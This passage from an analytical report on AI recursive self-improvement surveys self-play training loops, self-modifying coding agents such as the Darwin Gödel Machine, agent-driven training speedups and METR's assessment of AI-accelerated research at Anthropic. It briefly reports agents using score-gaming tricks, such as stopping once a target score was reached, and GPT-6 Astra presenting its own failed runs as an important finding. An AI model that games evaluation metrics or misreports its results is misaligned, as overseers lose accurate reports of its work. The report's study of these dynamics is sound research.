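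R-Quest's score stayed above R-Zero's peak in all ten rounds and reached its highest value, 51.92, in the last. The score collapsed in the later rounds when Li and colleagues removed the check for defects, and declined more gently when they removed the check for repeats.

This is good evidence that the collapse can be avoided, but weaker evidence that improvement lasts. R-Quest's best score in the first five rounds was 51.64, and the next five raised it by only 0.28 points. The loop also needed a much stronger model to get started.

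### Loops with outside checks

If poor judgement stops these loops, an independent check should keep them going for longer. He and colleagues give the example of integration, where finding a formula can be hard but a computer can check it by calculating a few values. Proof checkers, game rules and software tests offer similar checks. Unlike a majority vote, they don't become less reliable as the model attempts harder problems. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and its AlphaProof trained on millions of mathematical problems translated into a form that software can check.

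*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to programming problems that the model writes itself. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then practises predicting the output, finding an input that would produce it, and reconstructing a program from examples of inputs and outputs. When it sets problems, its reward is 1 minus its success rate at solving them, or zero if it always succeeds or always fails. The reward is therefore highest for problems the model can solve only occasionally.

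Because Python provides or checks the answers, wrong answer keys cannot build up as they did in R-Zero. Average scores on separate coding and mathematics tests rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. On tasks like those they trained on, the two larger models were still improving after 200 steps, while the smallest seemed to have levelled off.

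The smallest model's plateau suggests that a reliable judge doesn't remove every limit. Relying on such a judge also restricts what a model can practise. When Huang and colleagues ran Absolute Zero on their 4-billion-parameter model, the model scored only 46.42 in mathematics, lower than with R-Zero, perhaps because practising on code helps with mathematics only indirectly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites a study which found that self-play needs both control over what enters the training data and a reward tied to reality, and that it collapses by default if either fails.

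### Progress in small steps

Models can also keep improving by training on their own output without an outside judge if each round is only slightly harder than the last. Kellogg, in *Recursive Improvement*, describes a 2025 study in which small transformers trained on their own answers to progressively longer multiplications and more complex mazes. They kept improving over many rounds when a majority vote filtered the answers. Without the filter, performance stayed perfect for a couple of rounds before mistakes built up in an "error avalanche".

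The size of the steps matters because majority voting corrects errors only when the model is usually right. If each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the majority of five answers is wrong about 6% of the time, and the majority of 11 about 1%. But if each has a 60% chance of being the same wrong answer, the majority of five is wrong 68% of the time, and the majority of 11 about 75%. Small steps keep the model on problems it usually gets right, where voting helps. R-Zero does the opposite by rewarding the Challenger for problems on which only half of the Solver's answers agree.

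These results show that saturation after three or four rounds is not a general law. But the method needs problems with clear answers that can be made harder gradually. Kellogg expects it to make the most of abilities a model already has, not to create new ones. Multiplying longer numbers extends a procedure the model has partly learned, while inventing a better training method may require an idea that isn't an extension of anything in its practice problems.

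### From one model to its successors

Zhang and colleagues infer too much from the plateaus. R-Quest avoided R-Zero's collapse without changing the model's architecture, so the loop's design caused at least part of that collapse. The experiments were also small, since R-Zero's Solver trained for only 15 steps per round and the language models in these studies were far smaller than those at the frontier.

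Above all, these loops hold fixed most of what changes between generations of AI, including the model's size, architecture, original training data and training method. *What Improves, Who Drives It* points out that a system can keep producing better agents with a fixed update strategy, so better agents don't show that the system has become better at improving them. For example, R-Zero's Solver gets better at mathematics but never changes the reward or the filter.

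Changing the method can improve results more than running extra rounds. In the study by Li and colleagues, R-Quest's best score was 2.82 points higher than R-Zero's. In the original R-Zero experiment, the best score from later rounds was only about one point above the first round's. People designed R-Quest, although they used AI to diagnose R-Zero's faults. If a model had found those faults and designed the new loop itself, that would be much closer to recursive self-improvement than running more rounds of R-Zero.

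Larger models also start with more potential for this kind of improvement. Song and colleagues define a relative gap, which is the generation-verification gap divided by the room left for improvement. In the earlier example, it would be 10/60, or about 17%. With some judging methods, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute, although the ordinary gap had no such trend. A series of larger models could therefore produce successive S-curves, each with a higher plateau. But each larger model needs more compute, so this would not by itself be self-sustaining acceleration.

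The need for reliable judgement is more likely to carry over to successors. If AI researchers had to rely on their own opinion of which ideas were good, R-Zero would be a reasonable guide to the results. Experiments give them an outside check, as Python does for the model in Absolute Zero, but the cost of large experiments could limit how often they run them.

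## Experiments in which AI agents improve code, tools and training methods

AI agents that edit code have a reliable outside check on their changes, since tests can catch failures and timing can show whether a training script got faster. An agent can also edit part of itself, because it consists of a model and a scaffold of ordinary code, and it can rewrite the scaffold while the model's weights stay the same. The gains in these experiments still tend to shrink, but here the cause seems to be that each model can find only some of the improvements that exist.

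### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. They started with one simple agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a tool for running commands and another for viewing and replacing whole files. Each iteration had four steps:

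1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies logs of its own performance and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent adds this feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries ten tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and up to 190 more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code.

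After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best score had risen from 20% to 50%. Many of the changes were ones a software engineer might make, such as letting agents view part of a file or replace a single string instead of the whole file. Agents also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. This uses more compute per task, which may account for part of the rise.

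Two ancestors of the best agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that built only on the top scorer would have dropped the line that led to the best agent. To test whether the archive of earlier agents helped, Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a control that kept only the latest working agent. It did worse because a single bad change made later improvements harder.

Another control kept the archive but had the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, make every modification. Scores rose in the early iterations, then levelled off. The full system did better than both controls on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages. Its Polyglot score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

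The control with the fixed modifier is the best evidence here of feedback. Agents that had become better at coding were also better at improving agents, and progress lasted longer when they did the improving. But Zhang and colleagues report that scores rose continuously, not that the rise accelerated, and they leave open whether scores would have kept rising after 80 iterations. A success rate also can't exceed 100%, so scores would have to level off eventually even if the agents kept getting better at improving themselves.

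The improved agents went back into the next round, but the model, the archive and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. Later systems change some of these parts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent and all its descendants (its "clade") are. This measure suits recursive self-improvement better, since an agent with a high score may still be bad at producing better agents. Live-SWE-Agent modifies its own tools while it works on a task, rather than between rounds. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continues this line of work with "comparative evolution" of coding agents.

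### Agents that make training cheaper

Unlike a better scaffold, better training code can produce a better model. Google's AlphaEvolve (2025) is an agent that uses Gemini models to evolve programs. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites two of AlphaEvolve's reported results: a 23% speedup in a key kernel (a low-level routine that runs on the chips) used to train Gemini, and a better scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute.

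These savings directly help Google train the next Gemini, which can then power the next AlphaEvolve. But they are small compared with what a self-sustaining loop would need. If the kernel took up 5% of training time, a 23% speedup would shorten the whole run by only about 1%. Google would need about a hundred savings of 0.7% to double the compute it can use.

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built autoresearch, a similar loop for small language models. An agent edits the training script, trains a model for about five minutes on one chip, checks the result and tries again. In about two days it tried some 700 changes and found around 20 that worked together. These changes cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by about 11%, and Karpathy reported that they also helped a model with twice as many layers.

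Karpathy had missed these improvements when he tuned the code himself, but he did not consider them novel research. Many adjusted numerical settings, and some only changed the random seed, so their gains were probably luck. The improved script was not used to improve the agent, because the models it trains are far too weak to do research.

If the agent could repeat its 11% gain every two days, training would be more than a billion times faster after a year. The apple-picking model is an attempt to explain why this doesn't happen.

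### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty compare an AI agent to a robot in an orchard. The robot picks apples cheaply and faster than people do, but only people can reach the upper branches. Once the robot has cleared the lower branches, running it for longer yields almost no more apples.

Let h be the share of possible improvements that the agent can find. Let x be spending on agents, y spending on people, and a and b the rates at which each finds the remaining improvements. The share still undiscovered is then

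h × e^(−ax − by) + (1 − h) × e^(−by)

Agents and people both search for the improvements within the agent's reach, but only people can find the rest.

For example, suppose agents can find 40% of the improvements and search ten times as fast as people for the same money. If spending is measured in thousands of dollars, a is 1 and b is 0.1. The table gives the share of all improvements agents and people would each find alone.

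| Spending | Agents alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 35% | 18% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 86% |

Agents find more improvements than people for budgets up to about $5,000, but never find more than 40% of the total. The best plan is to spend about $1,800 on agents, which is enough for them to find a third of all improvements, and then switch to people. Finding that third with people alone would cost about $4,100. With a total budget of $10,000, this plan yields 71% of the improvements, compared with 63% for people alone.

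The model also explains why two agents achieve less than twice as much as one. Both look for the same easy improvements, so the second mostly finds what the first has already found. Two people's findings also overlap, but people can go on to find harder improvements.

In the Jones-type models, more capable AI permanently speeds up research. In the apple-picking model, each new AI model brings a one-time jump, after which research returns to the human pace. The trend could still look smooth, because companies release new models often and people use AI to speed up their own work. Cunningham and Shetty's rough estimates of the jump, as of March 2026, range from a week to a month of professional work on a well-studied problem.

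The model leaves out several things that could change the result, including compute shortages and collaboration between people and AI. It treats the search as random, although researchers can focus on promising areas. It also assumes a fixed stock of improvements, although a new idea from a person may create easy follow-up work for agents.

### A test on NanoGPT

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight chips. Contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in April 2026, through 82 successive records. METR (2026), in *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, counted four recent contributions credited to AI agents.

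These contributions have been fairly shallow. Cunningham and Shetty describe two that each cut training time by about 1%, one by using faster library functions and the other by combining two operations on the chip. The Muon optimiser, which people developed for the contest, cut it by 21%. Developers have since used Muon to train far larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, so a discovery made on NanoGPT can help developers build more capable AI.

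In a later study, *Expenditure horizon*, METR (2026) measured how much agents could improve the NanoGPT code on their own. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the human is better value above it. In the orchard example, the horizon is about $5,000.

People seem to need about 16 hours of work to make training 1% faster, based on interviews with two prolific contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500. This cost stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which implies that β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, was close to zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the estimates of working time are very uncertain.

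METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 for model use and chips, starting from a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to improve it, but their gains disappeared when METR retested them. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. That is comparable to one or two human contributions.

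The contest's maintainer would accept about 70% of the ideas from these two models, but called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants, most of which recombined the same few settings. The maintainer liked some of its work, including a faster way to load data, which it devised after timing the steps of its own training runs. He rejected several tricks that depended on the exact target score, such as stopping as soon as the score reached it.

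The dollar figures depend heavily on what human work costs. Opus 4.8's horizon would be only $120 if people could make training 1% faster for $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. The agents also used chips wastefully, and experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects a better set-up to lower the cost without raising the maximum speedup much.

The plateau probably reflects the agents' limits more than a lack of improvements to find. By July, the public record was already better than the agents' best results, although some contributors may have used AI. With the newer models, each doubling of spending also kept adding roughly the same improvement, even when spending reached thousands of dollars. In METR's experiment, the improvements did not feed back into the agents, because the improved code trained only small NanoGPT models, not the models running the agents.

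### Research judgement

Finding deeper improvements takes judgement about which experiments to run and what the results mean. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure this judgement separately from programming skill. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while the same agent, Opus 4.8, always writes and runs the code. The test has eight unpublished tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one chip.

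Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. If the best expert on a task needed 20 hours of compute to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model's compute multiplier would be 2. The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Frontier models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

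This is a striking acceleration, but the quality of the final results has not accelerated. Final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. The two trends can differ because progress within a run usually slows down. For example, if each doubling of compute adds 0.1 to the score, a model that needs half as much compute as the expert to reach a given score would finish only 0.1 higher with the same compute. Newer models are getting much faster at reaching results already within their ability, while the best results they can reach are improving more slowly.

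Their ideas were also rarely new. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 submissions and about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs, and it found none with a component that was missing from the existing literature. The human experts' submissions contained no such inventions either, so the tasks may not require them. With 40 hours of compute, combining known methods may be the better strategy for anyone.

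The results were less favourable when Epoch AI tested models on its own work. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that AI models in an earlier round of the tests could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into usable experiments. In one pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra allowed other models so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Jaffe and Sherburn saw a related weakness in Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The best human experts measured how much results varied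 by chance and ignored any gain smaller than that.

The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks differ. TasteVal gives the model a quick, reliable score after each experiment, so a bad idea is easy to notice. Epoch's tasks include planning research and designing graphics, where the model has to judge quality itself. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for the older Opus 4.5. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. But the multiplier fell by slightly more than half for both models, which suggests that models start from a lower level on messier tasks and gives no sign that progress on them is slower.

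In TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points since December 2025, so each point makes experimental compute about 15% more productive. That is almost as large as the rise in research effort per point that Cunningham and colleagues calculate is needed for a self-sustaining feedback loop. Jaffe and Sherburn find that the loop would sustain itself in a fully automated laboratory if γ, the value of one ECI point compared with running more AI researchers, were above about 0.21. Most of the range of existing estimates is above that threshold.

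The result is much weaker if people still do part of the work. If a third of research spending went to human researchers and more than about 30% to experiments, the loop would fall short across the whole range of γ. The calculation also assumes that judgement improves as fast in frontier research as on tasks that fit on one chip. TasteVal doesn't test skill at choosing which problems to work on, which may improve more slowly.

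### What a stronger model does to a plateau

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran other models in the scaffold that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without evolving it further. The table gives these models' scores on SWE-bench.

| Model | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the evolved agent scored 9.5 points above the best score in the original run. But in the original scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor, so the gains from one kind of improvement, such as a newer model, can depend on another, such as a better scaffold.

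The other experiments also suggest that stronger models reach higher plateaus. On NanoGPT, Opus 4.1 found no lasting improvement, while Opus 4.8 found one of about 1.5%. On TasteVal, 21% of GPT-5's runs were still improving after 30 of the 40 hours of compute, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. A plateau reached by a weaker model therefore doesn't show how far the method can go. A stronger model can usually start from the weaker one's best result and improve on it until it reaches its own limit.

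However, AI companies built these stronger models with more chips, data and human research, and none of them came out of the experiments. The process is recursive only if the improvements found at one plateau help build the next model, and whether it accelerates depends on how much they help.

In Cunningham and Shetty's model, whether self-improvement levels off or keeps compounding depends on how many new improvements come within reach when an agent gets better, and how much each one extends the next agent's reach. Suppose every extra point of reach makes half an improvement available, and every improvement adds 1.5 points to the next agent's reach. A gain of 10 points then leads to further gains of 7.5, 5.6 and so on, and the total, including the first 10, never exceeds 40. If every extra point made one improvement available instead, the gains would be 10, 15, 22.5 and so on, for as long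 as improvements stayed that plentiful.

Some parts of AI development may be above this threshold and others below it. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find many improvements to prompts and scaffolds but fewer to pretraining. Scaffolds could therefore improve quickly and then stall until a better-trained model becomes available.

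## Measurements inside AI companies: is progress speeding up?

Inside an AI company, AI can find improvements for the next model, which can then work on its own successor. Outsiders see little of this beyond the models the company releases. The most detailed look inside so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, and that AI was probably the main reason. The public evidence is much better for the speed-up than for its cause.

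### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and staff surveys. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also interviewed about 15 employees. METR neither requested nor had access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's own records.

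The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date most employees got access to them. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and then, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the fullest account of the results.

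That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on how difficulty is distributed among the test tasks. When a model begins to solve the hardest tasks, the size of its improvement depends on how much harder they are than the rest. Different assumptions about this distribution give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Lorica reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models.

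METR's overall judgement of "about twice" the old pace therefore rests partly on evidence it could not publish. The team was not unanimous, and said 1.3 times or three times the old pace would not have been surprising.

### A step, a steeper line or a curve

Each doubling of training compute adds a roughly constant number of ECI points, so a straight line on the index represents exponential growth. A break in the line could mean that one especially good model raised scores once and the old pace then resumed, that growth settled into a faster exponential, or that growth became super-exponential and the line began to curve upwards.

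The table uses invented numbers to show points gained after a break. The old pace is 15 points a year. In the first row, a single jump adds 7 points. In the second, the pace rises to 29 points a year and stays there. In the third, the pace starts at 22 points a year and rises by 28 each year.

| Months after the break | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 10.8 | 14.5 | 22 | 37 |
| Steeper line | 7.3 | 14.5 | 29 | 58 |
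| Upward curve | 6.4 | 14.5 | 36 | 100 |

All three have gained the same amount after six months, so measuring a single model at six months would not help to tell them apart, but measuring several models over a longer period would.

This problem was central to an argument in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had fitted a line through the AECI scores of its frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, about five months ahead of the trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that outside estimates put Mythos roughly on trend on Epoch's public index, while on Anthropic's version it represented about six months of progress in 2.2 months.

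Anthropic acknowledged an upward bend but said its size varied greatly with the data and method. In a passage quoted by the forum user andsoitis, the company attributed the bend to specific advances that human researchers had made without much help from the models of the time. Mythos also reportedly belonged to a new tier of models larger than Opus, so some of the jump could have come from model size alone.

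Then Claude Opus 4.7 scored only one point above the old line, within the margin of error. That was a reason to doubt that Anthropic's research had already sped up, and some readers concluded that Mythos had not sped it up. But Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos, so it did not advance the company's frontier, and it probably came too soon for work done with Mythos to have much effect. Its score couldn't show whether research would speed up later.

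Later models have largely ruled out a single jump in progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still see one jump at Mythos and no other change. The newer unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope about 1.6 times the old one also fits quite well. If so, part of the 1.9 is a one-time gain. The Opus models have recently improved faster than the Mythos models, at about 35 points a year compared with 27 to 29. dprkay suggests that the Opus models are partly catching up, because Anthropic can now train smaller models on a larger one's output. That gain would fade as the gap closed.

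It remains unclear whether progress has settled at a faster, steady pace or is still accelerating. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently, which would mean that progress was still accelerating. But dprkay adds that the error bars are large enough for the pattern to be noise. The data since the break cover only about a year, and the models differ in size as well as date.

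### Did AI cause it?

METR was confident that growth in Anthropic's training compute had not picked up enough to explain the speed-up. But compute may still have been growing, so the acceleration is not known to be self-sustaining.

METR estimated that by October 2026, AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would have contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without it would have been about 1.2. METR called the 80% a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. It also thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

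Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. In the interviews, one researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never got done, and that with AI the staff now tested far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured a non-AI factor that readers can't assess, because it is redacted in the published quotation, which dprkay reproduces.

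The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposes a rival explanation: the training advance that sped up OpenAI's progress in 2024 may have reached Anthropic about a year later. Progress across the industry roughly doubled its pace in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering, and almost all of that change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup in 2024, but showed one of about the same size in late 2025. No one credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, since agents were still too weak.

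This would explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. If OpenAI had already sped up, adding its models would make the earlier trend steeper and the later change smaller. The explanation is also consistent with Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which linked the acceleration in public measures to reasoning models. And it requires only one cause, while METR's account requires AI to replace the earlier causes just as they fade.

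However, METR saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not, including measures of training progress and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping. If a late switch to reasoning is the whole explanation, Anthropic's pace should now stay constant until another advance arrives. If AI is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the models get better at research, unless something else holds it back. Data from the next few models should make one of these explanations much harder to defend.

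### From code to research

Several company figures are much larger than METR's. One is the eightfold rise in code per engineer. Anthropic compares this with 2021 to 2025 in one place and with a period ending in 2024 in another. The baseline matters because coding agents were already in use in 2025. Tom's Hardware reports two more results from the same disclosure. Claude's success rate on the hardest and least specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. On a recurring test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast as the original, while Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast.

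None of these measures how fast the company improves its models. Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding and AI makes that half eight times as fast. What used to take a day then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of a day, so the researcher gets through about 1.8 times as much work. But research also needs experiments. If labour and experimental compute count equally, as in the formula Forethought uses, a 1.8-fold gain in labour makes algorithmic research about √1.8 = 1.3 times as fast. Better algorithms are also only one source of progress. If they previously supplied half of it, and growing training compute supplied the other half, overall progress speeds up by only 17%.

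The table applies the last two steps to several estimates of how much AI helps researchers.

| Gain in researchers' output | Pace of algorithmic research | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.8 (eight times faster coding) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

The first step may be too pessimistic because the calculation doesn't account for researchers choosing projects that need more code, which they may do once they can code much faster. Kwa (2026) of METR tried several standard economic models, and under all of them the eightfold figure implied a gain of more than twofold for researchers. But Kwa assumed that each line of code was as useful as before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the analysis.

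Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, takes the steps in the opposite direction in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starting from a doubling of the pace of overall progress. That would require algorithmic progress to be two to three times as fast and researchers' output to be four to nine times as high. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the gain from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that the gain needed today is tenfold.

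So even if the AECI line is straight because Anthropic's progress has only settled at a faster exponential, AI must be contributing more with each generation, unless some other input has grown faster too.

The share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, but it measures only an input to research. It would be the same whether the extra code was valuable or mostly wasted, and it can't keep growing at that rate. dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that the tenth of researchers who used models most spent at least $7,500 a day each on them by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, dprkay expects spending to become unaffordable after only a few more doublings.

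### Asking the staff

The gain to researchers therefore matters most, and nobody has measured it well. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra notes that this closely matches the tenfold estimate. But the staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

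Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers the fourfold gain that Anthropic reported for Mythos very unlikely if taken literally. It says such a gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before the Mythos announcement, estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year.

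Survey answers also depend on whether the question is about speed or value. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent estimated a threefold gain in speed from AI, but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in value. The gap may arise because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which saves a lot of time on work of little value. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and forecast 2.5-fold for March 2027.

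Anthropic's earlier staff survey was even weaker. METR (2026) reviewed it in May and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems, but trials have become harder to run. In a trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) began a larger trial with newer tools that August, but more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the results would understate the benefit.

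These estimates are hard to reconcile with METR's 80%. Under the assumptions in the table, AI would have to make researchers about six times as productive to raise the pace of progress from 1 to 1.7. A gain of 1.6 or even 2 would fall far short. Either Anthropic's researchers gain several times more from AI than most other evidence suggests, or AI accounts for less of the speed-up than METR thinks, or the formula gives labour too little weight. Newer internal models may well help far more than those in the older surveys, but most of the evidence that could settle this is redacted.

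### No visible bottleneck

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an early slowdown but only weak evidence about later years, because a shortage of compute for experiments may appear only once AI has multiplied research labour much further.

Readers cannot check it either. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative overall, to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose where a redaction affected its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of those conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check.

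The published evidence is limited both by what the benchmarks measure and by what Anthropic withheld. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Choosing a research direction is not one of those tasks. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff described early signs that it soon might.

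Companies can also train their models on the kinds of task used in benchmarks, which raises scores faster than general ability. If Anthropic began to do this more heavily in late 2025, the AECI would rise faster without an equal change in the models' usefulness for research. Tests can also understate progress. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate by August, so they no longer captured all of the models' gains. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that public models are getting harder to measure too.

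Commercial interest is a reason for caution about figures that only the company provides. Anthropic published its eightfold code figure days after filing to go public, and nobody had audited it. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its work, though it receives free access to their models. It concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its public risk report in August, so the company doesn't appear to have consistently exaggerated.

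That report said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

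### Anthropic's threshold

Whether the figure is just below or just above two matters because Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold under two conditions. It must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

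In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

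The policy's wording favours Cotra because an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one, and because AI need only be a plausible cause. The doubts about the 80% figure therefore matter less than they would if Anthropic had to prove that AI was the cause. But the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained stretch before AI contributed much. METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was relatively slow for Anthropic, so the ratio under the policy could be lower than 1.9. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks.

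The threshold has probably been met if METR's central judgement is right and carries over to other kinds of work, but the published data alone can't establish that. Meeting the threshold also wouldn't show that the feedback can sustain itself. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, self-sustaining feedback requires each further ECI point to raise research effort by about 15%. METR's public figures don't include the actual rise per point.

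## Curve fitting on public benchmarks

Anthropic redacted most of its internal evidence, but anyone can download public benchmark results and fit a curve to them. People have used such fits to argue both that AI progress is exponential and that it has begun to level off. The method's basic weakness is that an S-curve still far below its ceiling looks almost exactly like an exponential.

### How close the two curves are

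Suppose capability starts at 1 and at first doubles with each generation. The table compares an exponential with a logistic curve that has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Generation | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 8 | 32 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Logistic | 1 | 7.9 | 31 | 204 | 506 | 804 |
| Logistic is lower by | 0% | 1% | 3% | 20% | 51% | 80% |

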